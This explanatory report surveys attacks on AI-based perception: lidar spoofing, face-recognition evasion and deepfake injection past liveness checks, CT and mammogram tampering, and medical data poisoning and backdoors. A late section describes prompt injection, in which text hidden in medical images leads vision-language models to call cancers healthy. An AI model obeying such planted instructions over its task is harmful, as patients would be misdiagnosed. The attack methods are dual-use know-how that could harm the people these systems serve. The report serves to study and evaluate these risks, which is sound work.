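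An attacker can fire timed laser pulses at a car's lidar so that it records an object where there is none. A false car directly ahead should make the victim brake hard, but it is difficult to create one within about five metres of a modern lidar, because a real object that close would return a dense and detailed set of points. The attacker might do better with a false car farther away, though it would have to keep moving convincingly. If the tracking software follows it and the prediction software forecasts that it will cut in, the planning software may brake.

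Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which keeping up a prediction error for six frames was substantially harder than causing it in one. If a false object appears in 90% of frames and each frame is independent, the chance that it appears in six frames in a row is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. At 70% per frame, the chance falls to about 12%. Real frames are not independent, so sustaining an attack may be easier than these figures suggest. An attack that works from one angle will often work a moment later, and tracking software can bridge a short gap.

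A real driving system may also ignore an error that makes a simplified research version fail. In one study, researchers placed objects around a parked car so that a network predicted the car would move, and the car under attack would brake for it. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, does not make predictions for objects that are barely moving, so Zhang and colleagues think the error would not affect the rest of the system. Apollo also relies mainly on lane markings to predict movement unless the object is close and the road has no clear markings, so an attack on its prediction network would matter only in some places.

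Combining sensors makes attacks harder. But Zhang and colleagues examined 59 attacks on object detection or localisation (working out where the vehicle is), and researchers had tested only four of them (about 7%) on systems that combined sensors. It is therefore unclear whether the other 55 would work on such systems.

Fifteen specialists in vehicle security each checked a graph of an attack from a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six measures. These ratings suggest that the graphs describe the attacks fairly, but they are expert judgements, and nobody drove a car to test whether each obstacle would stop the attack.

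Khan and colleagues expect less protection from combined sensors. An attacker who understands how the software reconciles camera and lidar detections could feed both sensors the same false object. The software might then be more confident in the object because both sensors detected it. Only seven of the 48 papers they reviewed attacked combined sensors, and some of those interfered with just one sensor. Like the other survey, though, theirs finds that researchers have hardly tested this protection.

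### How many studies tested the real thing

Khan and colleagues write that 15 of their 48 papers, or 31%, included real-world testing, and that fewer still tried different weather or lighting. The figure is approximate, because their main table appears to list real-world conditions for more than 15 papers. It also does not measure how many papers tested a product on sale, such as a car, since a team can test in the real world by putting stickers on a real sign and filming it with its own camera and model.

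Neither vehicle survey reports how many papers attacked a commercially available car. If Khan and colleagues counted every such attack as a real-world test, the share of papers that did this can be no higher than the share that ran real-world tests. Wang and colleagues showed that such studies are possible by trying sign attacks on commercial cars.

Cost explains part of the gap. Khan and colleagues point out that a realistic test needs a closed track, safety drivers and an instrumented car, which most university laboratories cannot afford. Companies also rarely let academics examine how their software combines sensor data. Researchers therefore rely on simulators and driving datasets such as KITTI, which contains camera images and lidar readings from real streets.

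Both survey teams faced the same limits when they tried attacks of their own. Khan and colleagues pasted pictures of pedestrians into street scenes from the KITTI dataset and added matching lidar points to simulate a laser attack on both camera and lidar. They did not build the lasers, and they say their experiment tests only what the software would do if an attacker could produce such signals. One obstacle is that automotive cameras have filters that block much of the infrared light the attacker would need.

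In another collection of recorded drives, Zhang and colleagues switched the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracking software discarded the car's history and started again, which left the system with too little information to predict where the car would go. A brief error can therefore spread through the software, but an attacker would still have to cause the wrong label on a real road.

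### What a count of papers cannot measure

The number of papers on an attack depends heavily on how easy that attack is to study. Of the 48 papers in Khan and colleagues' main table, 17 attack cameras, 17 attack lidar, seven attack radar and seven attack combined sensors. These counts don't measure how often criminals attack each type of sensor. Researchers can print a patch and test it on freely available images, whereas attacks on radar need radio equipment and knowledge of signal processing.

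Publication bias is a further problem. It arises when a study's result affects its chance of appearing in print. A successful attack makes a clear and surprising paper, while a failed one may leave reviewers wondering whether the team simply did it badly. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, p the chance that a success gets published and q the chance that a failure does, then the share of published attempts that report success is

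s·p / (s·p + (1 − s)·q)

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 teams attack a product and ten succeed. All ten successes are published, but only ten of the 90 failures are. A survey of the 20 published papers would find a success rate of 50%, five times the true rate of 10%. Better search rules would not help, because the other 80 results were never published. In a real field, nobody can work out the true rate without knowing how many attempts went unpublished.

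The danger can also look smaller than it is because some attacks are never published. A criminal with a reliable method has good reason to keep it secret, and a company that discovers an attack may prefer not to disclose it. Published research could therefore overstate how easily researchers' attacks work and still miss some attacks that cause losses.

Estimating how often attacks happen requires counting attempts on systems in use, or at least sending questionnaires to the people who run them. ID.me's figure of more than 80,000 attempts is such a count, but calculating a rate also requires the total number of identity checks. 80,000 attempts would be one in 100 if the company had made eight million checks in those six months, and one in 1,000 if it had made 80 million.

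## Have face recognition systems in use been fooled?

Criminals have used fake faces to get past identity checks at a Chinese tax office and at payment companies, and researchers have got past commercial services in tests. In most of these cases, the network correctly matched the picture to the victim, but earlier checks failed to detect that the victim wasn't really in front of the camera. Researchers can also make a network mistake one person for another. This works well on research models, but there is much less evidence that it works on commercial products, and none of the criminal cases below depended on it.

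### From the camera to the match

Suppose a bank lets Alice open an account from her phone by photographing her identity card and then filming her face. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (Amada, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of check as two tests, and she must pass both. Liveness detection looks for evidence that a live person is in front of the camera, sometimes by asking her to blink or turn her head. Face matching then compares the video with the photo on the card.

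An attacker who wants to pass as Alice can interfere at several points.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Step that fails | Does the matching network misjudge the face? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Shows the camera a photo, a screen or a mask | Liveness detection | Usually not, because the picture looks like Alice |
| Injection | Feeds the software false video in place of the camera's | The link between camera and software, then liveness detection | Usually not, for the same reason |
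| Adversarial pattern | Wears a calculated pattern, for instance on glasses | Matching | Yes |
| Blended photo | Gets an official document with a photo made from two faces | Enrolment, when the office accepts the photo | Partly, because the photo resembles both people |

In *Virtual camera detection*, Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025) explain why injection can defeat defences that work against presentation attacks. A photo held up to a camera has edges and a flat surface, and a screen may flicker. Injected video isn't filmed from a photo or screen in front of the attacker's camera, so a check for paper or screens may find nothing wrong.

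The false video is often a deepfake. *Face Deepfakes* (Fernando, Priyasad and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes face swapping, which puts the victim's face on someone else's moving head, from face reenactment, which animates a still picture of the victim. Either can produce a face that blinks or nods on request.

Better matching does not stop these attacks, because a more accurate network is more likely to recognise Alice in a good fake video of her as well as in a real one.

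### Photos that blend two people

In a morphing attack, an accomplice with a clean record applies for a passport using a photo that blends their face with a wanted person's. The passport is genuine, and both people may be able to travel on it.

FaceNet's squared distances, with the example threshold of 1.1, make it easy to see why this could work. If two people are a squared distance D apart, a point halfway between them on the sphere is at a squared distance of

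2 − √(4 − D)

from each. For two strangers with D = 1.6, well above the threshold, the result is about 0.45. The system would reject either person as the other but accept both as the person in the blended photo.

Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni showed in 2014 that two commercial face matchers accepted blended photos as pictures of both people. Fooling a border gate could be harder. The gate may use a much stricter threshold, a real blended photo will not fall exactly halfway between the two faces, and a traveller's face on the day differs from any stored picture of it.

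In 2018 a member of the German activist group Peng! said she had obtained a genuine German passport with a photo that combined her face with that of Federica Mogherini, then the European Union's foreign policy chief. The stunt tested whether a passport office would issue the passport, but not whether Mogherini could have used it at a border. Applicants can't supply a blended photo if the office takes the picture itself.

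### The patterned glasses of 2016

The best-known attack on matching itself used printed glasses frames. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) calculated colour patterns for the frames and printed them for about 22 cents a pair. Three of the researchers wore the frames, and each tried both to avoid recognition (dodging) and to pass as a specific other person (impersonation).

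The researchers chose glasses for practical reasons. When they could change every pixel of a face in an image file, they fooled the system every time with an average change of only 1.7 brightness steps. But printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 steps, which would have obscured such small changes. The patterns on the frames were much stronger, and bystanders might take them for a fashion choice.

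The team attacked two research networks they had trained themselves, one to recognise 10 people and the other 143. They knew all the weights, so these were white-box attacks. In each attempt, the wearer stood at a fixed distance from the camera, in a room without outside windows, while it took 30 to 50 pictures.

| Network | Wearer | Pictures that dodged recognition | Pictures recognised as the target | The same, if the network also had to reach a confidence threshold |
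|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 people | B | 97.22% | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | C | 80% | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Dodging was easier than impersonation because any wrong name counted as success. Success at impersonation depended heavily on who the wearer and the target were. Wearer B, a 24-year-old South Asian woman, passed as a 24-year-old Middle Eastern man in most pictures but seldom as Colin Powell, who was 79. Requiring a minimum confidence for a match stopped two of the six impersonations completely, and most products that verify identity have a threshold of some kind.

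Wearer C could not dodge the smaller network with ordinary-sized frames and needed larger ones. He was the only person in its training pictures who wore glasses, and the researchers think the network had learned to associate glasses with him. A network trained on many people with glasses might not make this association.

Both networks chose from a fixed list of names, whereas most current products compare two embeddings. The results therefore show that a wearable pattern can mislead a deep network under good conditions, but they do not measure how often one would fool an airport gate or a banking app.

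### Tests on commercial matchers

Sharif and colleagues also reported impersonating people to a commercial face recognition system without knowing how it worked internally. Their follow-up, *Adversarial Generative Nets* (2018), claimed that glasses designed to fool face recognition could be more dangerous than their first study had found.

Later researchers have tried other objects. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), Zolfi and colleagues printed a pattern on face masks and tested them on 15 men and 15 women. A research model's accuracy fell from 74.83% to 5.72% with paper masks and to 4.61% with fabric ones. This was a better test than one with three wearers, and the same pattern worked for many people, but the attack only hid who the wearers were.

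An outsider usually has to rely on a transfer attack, and *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) treats success at such attacks as crucial in judging whether a pattern is practical. *RSTAM* (2022) describes earlier physical attacks as less than ideal against commercial systems and claims that a person wearing one of its printed masks can pass as someone else to such systems.

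Staff at MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that does research for the government, have also evaded a commercial face identification service with a physical attack, according to PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*. They aimed to make the service return a particular wrong identity, and combined the attack with ordinary hacking steps, such as finding valid accounts. The exercise shows that skilled people could do this, but it isn't evidence that criminals had.

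Commercial matchers can therefore be fooled. But the work on products consists of a few demonstrations, mostly by teams that were trying to fool them, and it gives no reliable estimate of how often a pattern would fool a typical product.

### How well liveness detection works

Presentation attacks were once easy. Xinhuanet's *Beware! Waving your hands in pictures may result in fingerprint theft* (2019) quotes Deng Huijie, a cybersecurity professor in Singapore, as saying that personal photos posted online unlocked 70% of users' face checks in his test. The article does not name the products or explain how he chose the users, so the figure is weak evidence about products in general.

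In 2023, NIST published a broader test of 82 programs from 45 developers against nine kinds of presentation attack, ranging from a photo held up to the camera to elaborate masks. Some programs were good at catching one kind, but none caught all nine. NIST tested only software that examines ordinary pictures without asking the person to do anything. The results do not apply to phones with depth sensors, because those phones collect more information.

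Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Seeing is Living?*, tested liveness services that six large Chinese suppliers already sold to companies. The researchers replaced the suppliers' names with codes. Their LiveBugger system created deepfakes from a single photo of each victim and sent them to the services. They counted an attempt as a success only if the fake passed liveness detection, any deepfake detection and face matching.

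| What the user has to supply | Services tested | Results for the most successful fakes |
|---|---|---|
| A photo | 5 | Over 95% passed on two services |
| A short video | 5 | At least about 40% passed on every service, and over 90% on one |
| A video of the user reading digits aloud | 4 | Over 60% passed on one service |
| A video of the user making requested movements | 2 | About 80% passed on one service |

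Asking the user to speak or move added little security. One supplier advertised that it checked whether the user's lips matched the spoken digits, but its service accepted a video in which the lips did not move. Another supplier's check stopped every fake with mismatched lips, but the researchers got past it with fakes whose lips matched the digits.

By contrast, older presentation attacks, which use photos or replayed videos, hardly ever got past these services. Suppliers had apparently prepared for those attacks but not for deepfakes. Most had no deepfake detection, and one of the detectors that did exist performed worse than chance on some tests, passing only 37% of real videos but about 60% of the fakes from one method.

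The services also rejected many real people, accepting between 25% and 97% of genuine videos depending on the supplier. Real customers would probably do better, because these videos came from a research collection rather than from people following on-screen instructions. Still, a supplier that already turns away many honest users cannot simply make its check stricter.

Suppliers outside China did not do much better. Four services from three suppliers, in Germany, France and South Korea, accepted between 52% and 90% of the fakes. The German supplier had passed tests under ISO 30107-3, the international standard for presentation attacks, yet its two services accepted 84% and 82% of them. A certificate under that standard is therefore not evidence that a product can stop injection attacks.

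One of the four demonstration apps resisted the attack. It checked whether each video frame followed naturally from the last, and the researchers could only lower its confidence that the video was fake to about its decision threshold.

### From a supplier's flaw to an app

Li and colleagues then attacked four apps whose makers had bought these services: an airline's, an insurer's, a financial company's and one for city services. Each had between 15 million and 330 million users or downloads. Volunteers registered accounts, and the researchers got through the face check in all four apps by replacing the camera's video on a device they controlled.

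This is stronger evidence than a test of a liveness model alone, because the attack had to work in the finished app. But the volunteers had agreed to the use of their accounts. A thief might also need the victim's password or phone number, and a bank could still block a suspicious payment.

The suppliers acknowledged the findings, and one announced work on deepfake detection. The success rates are for products from around 2021. The same products' rates may be higher or lower now, since both fakes and detectors have improved. A flaw in one supplier's service can probably still expose the customers of many apps, and the people who run those apps may not know how the service works.

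### Live face swaps in 2025 and 2026

Early fakes were often prerecorded. An app can make recordings harder to use by asking for movements in a random order. Software that swaps faces live gets around this because the attacker makes the movements and the software shows them on the victim's face.

In December 2025 MITRE published a case in which staff at iProov, a company that sells face verification, injected live face swaps into identity checks on phones. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that, in a test environment, the staff got past liveness checks and completed verification under a false identity. The result fits well with LiveBugger's, but iProov chose the attack and sells protection against it.

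Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, studied whether random movements could still help if software examined the picture while the person moved. A swapped face tends to look worse at unusual angles or when something passes in front of it. Six volunteers took part in 108 live sessions. They appeared as themselves in 36 and used one of two public face-swap programs to pose as 24 different people in the other 72.

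The researchers first measured how well a deepfake detector separated real sessions from attacks. They used AUC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real session. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. The AUC was 0.878 while the volunteers held still and 0.988 over the movements that followed.

The differences between movements are uncertain because there were only six volunteers. Turning the head made both programs' fakes easier to detect, while smiling and other expressions made no clear difference. Covering part of the face made one program's fakes harder to detect, lowering the AUC from 0.910 for holding still to 0.840. That program had a feature for handling objects in front of the face. A supplier that asked users to cover part of their face because this had exposed older fakes could therefore weaken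 its own check.

The attacks were also slower. Volunteers took a median of 3.1 seconds to satisfy a request as themselves, and 3.6 or 4.0 seconds with a swapped face. But some of the extra time came from software delays, which faster computers could reduce.

The complete prototype let through 2 of the 72 attacks and rejected 4 of the 36 real sessions. At that rate, a bank with 10,000 honest applicants would turn away about 1,100. The true rates could easily be quite different, since all six volunteers came from one broad ethnic group and the researchers left out sessions that ran out of time. The study is a good reason to combine movement with deepfake detection, but the researchers tested their own prototype rather than a product, so the results don't show how many attacks current banking apps would stop.

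Another approach is to check where the video comes from. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues trained a model to recognise software posing as a camera by how it responds to changes in settings. The model separated attacks from real sessions with an AUC above 0.9. The researchers work for Verigram, which sells identity checks, and their test used the company's own data.

### The Chinese tax-invoice fraud

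In the clearest criminal case, which came to wide attention in 2021, prosecutors in Shanghai said a group had fooled the identity check on a government tax platform so that its shell company could issue fake invoices. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, the prosecutors had charged two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, who had been operating since 2018.

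The group bought personal details and sharp photographs on the black market and used an app to make the faces nod, blink and open their mouths. A suspect described using a special phone that sent the platform the finished video instead of the camera feed. Liveness detection accepted the recording as live, and the assumption that the video came from the phone's camera was wrong. The matching network probably worked as intended, because the pictures were of the people whose identities the group had bought.

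Later accounts have confused two points. AVID (2023), a public database of AI failures, files the case under adversarial examples, although nothing in the newspaper's account suggests that the group calculated changes to mislead a network. It also states that the fraudsters collected $77 million. The newspaper gives a similar sum, 500 million yuan ($76.2 million), but as the face value of the fake invoices, which is not what someone selling them for a fee would earn.

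Other customers may also have used the method. Yuan (2021) reported on a case from the same prosecutors' office that also grew out of a huge invoice fraud and involved the same kind of animated photographs. The people in that case had helped others get past face checks in payment, security and government apps, and were held criminally liable for misusing personal information. It was probably the same affair, but the report does not name the people involved.

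### Thefts from payment accounts

Other criminals have used fake faces to steal money directly. OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025) describes a man in Nanjing who bought the personal data of 1.95 million people. He used face-swapping software to get into 23 accounts on a financial platform and stole 15,996 yuan. A court sentenced him to four and a half years in prison.

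A university student in Changsha used fake face videos to pass checks on payment platforms, enabling the theft of more than 50,000 yuan. OECD's *AI Deepfake Technology Used in Bank Fraud Scheme in China* (2026) reports that the student bought the tools online, worked with fraud and money-laundering groups, and went to prison.

In both cases the platform accepted a false video as a live customer, so its liveness check failed. If the fake faces were good likenesses, the matching networks again gave the correct result. The OECD's accounts are short, machine-written summaries of news reports, with no detail on whether the criminals injected the videos or played them to a camera. It is therefore impossible to tell whether better protection of the camera feed would have stopped them.

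The sums are small, but the method can be repeated. Police in Qingdao broke up a network that had made more than 50,000 fake face videos for registering accounts, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026). The summary does not give the number of successful registrations.

### Do criminals attack the camera or the matcher?

These cases and the New Jersey fraud against ID.me support the view that criminals mostly manipulate what the camera sees or replace what it sends to the software. In the ID.me fraud, a man used wigs and fake driving licences that carried photographs of himself. The network correctly matched his face to the photographs, so the fraud relied on the false licences.

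Five cases are too few to support a precise claim. If 30% of all criminal attacks targeted the matcher, a random sample of five would still include no such attacks about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). These cases are also not a random sample, since four come from China and all came to the attention of the police. ID.me's count of more than 80,000 attempts supports the same conclusion, but a company can only count the attacks it notices.

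A thief who wants to get into another person's account has little reason to attack the matcher, because a fake made from a photo of the victim should get past any good one. Calculating a pattern to fool the matcher takes more skill, the pattern may not work on the bank's product, and the thief would still have to pass the liveness check.

A wanted person walking past a police camera needs only to avoid recognition, which was easier than impersonating someone in the glasses experiment. If it worked, there would be no robbed customer to report it, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence that it hasn't happened than it is for impersonation. But a hat and an ordinary mask may work well enough that few people would bother with a pattern computed to fool the system.

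Companies that sell protection often say deepfake attacks are growing fast. According to SecurityBrief US, iProov's chief scientist spoke of an "explosion in attack vectors" over the previous 12 months but gave no figures. Any figure would also need an explanation of what it measures. In Verigram's data, 2,812 sessions, or 8.6% of the total, are attacks, but the company assembled the data to train a detector, so this isn't the share of its customers' traffic that is fraudulent.

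Totals for "deepfake fraud" can also include cases with no face recognition at all. BusinessLIVE's *‘Deepfake’ scam uncovered in China* (2023) reports that a criminal in the Chinese city of Baotou used a swapped face on a video call to pose as a man's friend and persuaded him to transfer 4.3 million yuan. The loss was far larger than those in Nanjing and Changsha combined, but the fake fooled a person rather than a face recognition system, so better liveness detection at a bank would not have prevented it.

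## Can AI that reads medical images be deceived?

Researchers have deceived networks that read eye photographs, X-rays, mammograms and CT scans, and some of their altered images deceived radiologists too. The experiments below used research models or general-purpose AI models, so they don't show how an FDA-authorised product would respond. To alter a patient's images, an outsider would have to break into a hospital's or supplier's computers, but the staff who take the images wouldn't need to, and some of them could profit from a false reading.

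### From the scanner to the radiologist

A CT scanner builds a three-dimensional picture from many X-ray slices. A computer beside the scanner sends the slices over the hospital's network to a digital archive. AI software can collect a copy from the archive and return its findings, such as a mark around a possible tumour. A radiologist then opens the scan on another computer and writes a report.

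In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) examined where an attacker could change a scan on its way through a hospital. The table covers those points and the ones that involve AI software.

| Point on the route | What the attacker needs | What the attacker can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Camera or scanner | To take the picture, or to tamper with the lens | Pictures from that device |
| Computer beside the scanner | Malware, perhaps disguised as an update | Scans from that device |
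| Cable to the archive | A short time in the room, and unencrypted traffic | Scans from that device |
| Archive | A stolen password or a flaw in the software | Potentially every scan |
| Connection to an outside AI supplier | Access to the connection or to the supplier's computers | Copies sent to the AI |
| Radiologist's computer | Malware | Scans opened on that computer |
| Training data | A job that involves contributing images | The model, and so its later readings |

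If an attacker alters a scan before it reaches the archive, both the software and the radiologist get the altered version. If the attacker alters only the software's copy, the radiologist still has the original and may notice that the software's answer doesn't match it.

With a hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues tested whether they could intercept its scans by connecting a device to a network cable. They waited one night until cleaners opened the doors, then took 30 seconds to connect a small computer and hide it under a floor panel. They could control it wirelessly from a waiting room about 20 metres away. When they scanned a medical dummy, the scanner's computer sent the pictures over the network twice, and the team could read both copies because neither was properly encrypted. Within ten minutes, they also had the passwords of more than 27 staff members.

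The test was realistic but covered only one hospital. The company that supplied the archive software had more than 2,000 installations. It told the team that its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because it was "not common practice". Some hospitals may have started encrypting it since 2019.

### Changes too small for a doctor to see

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, attacked three research networks, one each for detecting diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and melanoma, a skin cancer. The team made all three by further training the same ImageNet network on public medical images.

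The researchers tried two kinds of evasion attack. The first changed every pixel too slightly for a person to notice, taking 20 small steps and recalculating the gradient at each one. The second added a visible patch calculated to work on any picture. They prepared each attack once on the victim network itself and once on a substitute.

| Pictures | Accuracy, eyes | Accuracy, chest X-rays | Accuracy, skin |
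|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible changes, victim network known | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible changes, prepared on a substitute | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Calculated patch, victim network known | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Calculated patch, prepared on a substitute | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.37% |
| Patch made from an ordinary medical picture | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Each network had only two possible answers, so 0% accuracy means the attacker could choose the result every time. The ordinary patches did much less harm, which suggests that calculating the patch's pattern mattered more than covering part of the picture.

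The transfer attacks were probably easier than an attack on a product would be, because the substitute model had the same design as the model being attacked. Finlayson and colleagues argue that an attacker could guess a product's design, since most successful medical networks start from one of a few ImageNet models. But a supplier may also use private training data and extra processing steps, and the experiment did not test how much those would hinder an attack.

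Even smaller changes can deceive these systems. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, cites experiments in which a change of 0.004 per pixel, about one step on a 256-step brightness scale, reduced accuracy to 25.6% on CT scans, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI scans.

A radiologist who looked at one of these altered X-rays should interpret it the same way as the original and could overrule the software, unless automation bias led them to accept its answer. Products such as IDx-DR give a result without a doctor reading the image, so an attacker who fooled only the model could change the patient's care. An attack on triage software could delay the reading of an emergency scan.

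### Adding and removing tumours

An attacker can also change the medical content of a scan, for instance by adding a tumour. The software and the doctor may then both read the altered scan correctly but misdiagnose the patient, much as a face matcher correctly recognises Alice in a deepfake of her.

Mirsky and colleagues did this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained together, one to make fake images and the other to tell them from real ones. Their program cuts a small cube out of a CT scan, blanks the middle and has the first network fill the gap to match the tissue around it.

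The team trained one version on lung tumours 10 to 16 millimetres across, so it fills the gap with a tumour. They trained another on harmless spots less than 3 millimetres across, so it fills the gap with healthy-looking tissue. The program then adds noise like the scanner's and pastes the cube back into the scan. It needs no human help, so an attacker could leave it running inside a hospital network with no direct internet connection.

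Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years' experience, each read 80 scans without knowing that any were false. The team also gave the scans to a network that had won a $1 million lung cancer contest in 2017.

| Scans | Radiologists' readings | Network's readings |
|---|---|---|
| 30 with tumours added | Cancer in 89 of 90 | Cancer in 30 of 30 |
| 30 with tumours removed | No cancer in 81 of 90 | No cancer in 26 of 30 |
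| 10 unaltered, with cancer | Cancer in 29 of 30 | Cancer in 10 of 10 |
| 10 unaltered, without cancer | No cancer in 30 of 30 | No cancer in 10 of 10 |

These counts come from the paper's detailed results, which differ from its summary in two places. The radiologists' error rate on removed tumours is 94% in the summary, but 81 of 90 is 90%. The network is also described there as wrong on every altered scan, but it still found cancer in four. The attack usually worked by either set of figures.

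Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added tumours and 87% of those with removed ones. With five scans of each kind and three readers, that would be 9 and 13 of 15 readings. The warning seems to have helped against added tumours, but there were too few readings to tell how much.

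A cruder attack, which automatically pasted copies of real tumours into scans, failed. One of the radiologists identified all ten altered scans as fake, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake. The pasted tumours had the wrong image noise and cut across airways.

In ordinary work, a radiologist can often check a patient's earlier scans and notes, and a large tumour with no history might prompt a second scan, but the patient could still suffer in the meantime. The radiologists thought all the added tumours needed follow-up and a third needed immediate surgery or a biopsy (the removal of tissue for testing).

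### Can radiologists spot a fake mammogram?

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) also used GANs to add and remove signs of cancer, this time in mammograms. They trained their own diagnostic network on images from a Pittsburgh hospital, then altered the test images it had classified correctly.

The network misclassified 251 of the 363 altered pictures, or 69.1%. It found no cancer in 42 of the 44 pictures from which the team had removed it, but found cancer in only 209 of the 319 to which they had added it. One possible reason is that the network was already biased towards "no cancer" results. It had missed 30 of the 74 real cancers in the test, a poor rate for a product, so the results may not apply to better software.

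Five breast radiologists then judged which pictures in a mixed set were real and which were fake. Afterwards they studied 100 pairs of real and altered pictures and took a second test with new pictures.

| Reader's experience | Fakes spotted, before and after training | Real pictures recognised as real, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29%, then 30% | 94%, then 85% |
| 13 years | 51%, then 65% | 65%, then 49% |
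| 12 years | 35%, then 51% | 100%, then 97% |
| 7 years | 71%, then 70% | 94%, then 95% |
| Less than 1 year | 44%, then 27% | 61%, then 65% |

A reader who labels half the fakes and half the real pictures as fake is doing no better than guessing. The reader with 13 years' experience came close to that after the training, while the one with seven years' experience was clearly good at the task both before and after it, so years of practice did not predict who would do well.

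Even the best reader would struggle to find rare fakes. Suppose someone had altered one mammogram in 10,000. At the rates in the first test, the reader with seven years' experience would have a 71% chance of spotting it, but would also flag about 600 real mammograms, more than a hospital could investigate.

Zhou and colleagues asked the readers whether pictures were real, not whether they showed cancer. A radiologist could fail to recognise a fake and still make the right diagnosis, so the study doesn't measure how often tampering would mislead radiologists. Mirsky and colleagues' test had fewer readers but is better evidence that altered scans can cause wrong diagnoses.

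Making a network resistant to tiny pixel changes may not protect it against realistic changes like these. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) warns that a medical model could pass tests that use tiny pixel changes and still be vulnerable to realistic ones.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker with no access to patients' scans may still have access to the images a model learns from. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can compromise a medical model, typically with an attack success rate of at least 60%. They argue that success depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the training data.

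In one example, an insider adds 250 pictures to a collection of a million, and a model trained on it misses early lung cancers in certain groups of patients. A technician who added five a day could do this in 50 working days without special access. The hospital might take years to find out, because the errors would resemble the unequal care some groups already receive.

This example is hypothetical, as are all eight of the paper's detailed scenarios. Abtahi and colleagues base their claim that a larger training set offers no protection on a study that they list among work on language models, so it may not hold for networks that read scans.

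Researchers have also planted backdoors in medical image models. According to *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), Feng and colleagues hid a trigger in an image's frequencies, the coarse and fine patterns that make it up, and tested it on three collections of medical images. Such a trigger can be harder to see than a sticker in one corner.

A hospital can also download a component that contains a backdoor. *BAPLe++* (2026) considers hospitals that adapt a large ready-made medical model by adding a learned prompt, a small component that steers the model without changing its weights. A dishonest supplier could train a backdoor into the prompt or publish a backdoored prompt on a site such as Hugging Face, where developers share models.

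To use a backdoor, the attacker must later put the trigger into a patient's image, so they still need access to scans. Poisoning that makes a model worse for a whole group of patients needs no trigger, but it doesn't let the attacker choose the result for one person.

### Instructions hidden in a picture

A vision-language model accepts images and text and answers in text. Text inside an image can therefore act as an instruction to the model. Attacking a model this way is called prompt injection, and it does not require the attacker to calculate a gradient or know the model's weights.

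In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested whether hidden instructions could deceive four general-purpose models from 2024. They used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer, including CT and MRI scans, ultrasound and photographs of skin. They placed instructions in the written request, in the image itself or in an image shown just before it. One instruction was to name the organ but describe it as healthy.

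| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Faint or tiny writing did about as much harm as large, clear writing on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint writing was less effective on the two Claude models. When the researchers asked the models to behave ethically, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error rate under attack fell from 64.8% to 27.8%, while the other three did not improve significantly. The models also missed many cancers without any attack, so a hospital would already have had good reason not to rely on them.

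Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested four models on 100 clips of surgical and endoscopic video. When misleading text was on screen throughout, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 80% to 50%. The older Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 74% to 22%, so the newer model was more resistant but still not safe. The attack could cause false alarms as well as misses. On clips without bleeding, a false message that there was bleeding cut another model's accuracy (Qwen 2.5-VL) from 70% to 3%.

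Mesko found no generative AI on the FDA's device list as of September 2026, so these results mainly concern future products and doctors who use general models on their own initiative. A doctor who uploads a scan through a web browser may give an attacker an easier route than going through the hospital's archive. Clusmann and colleagues note that a malicious browser extension could change the request before it reaches the model.

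### Billing fraud and other motives

In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a policy article in *Science*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) argued that American medicine gives people financial reasons to deceive AI. Doctors and hospitals want larger payments from insurers, who want to pay less. Some providers already bill for a more expensive service than the one they performed, a practice called upcoding. The article describes medical fraud as a $250 billion industry.

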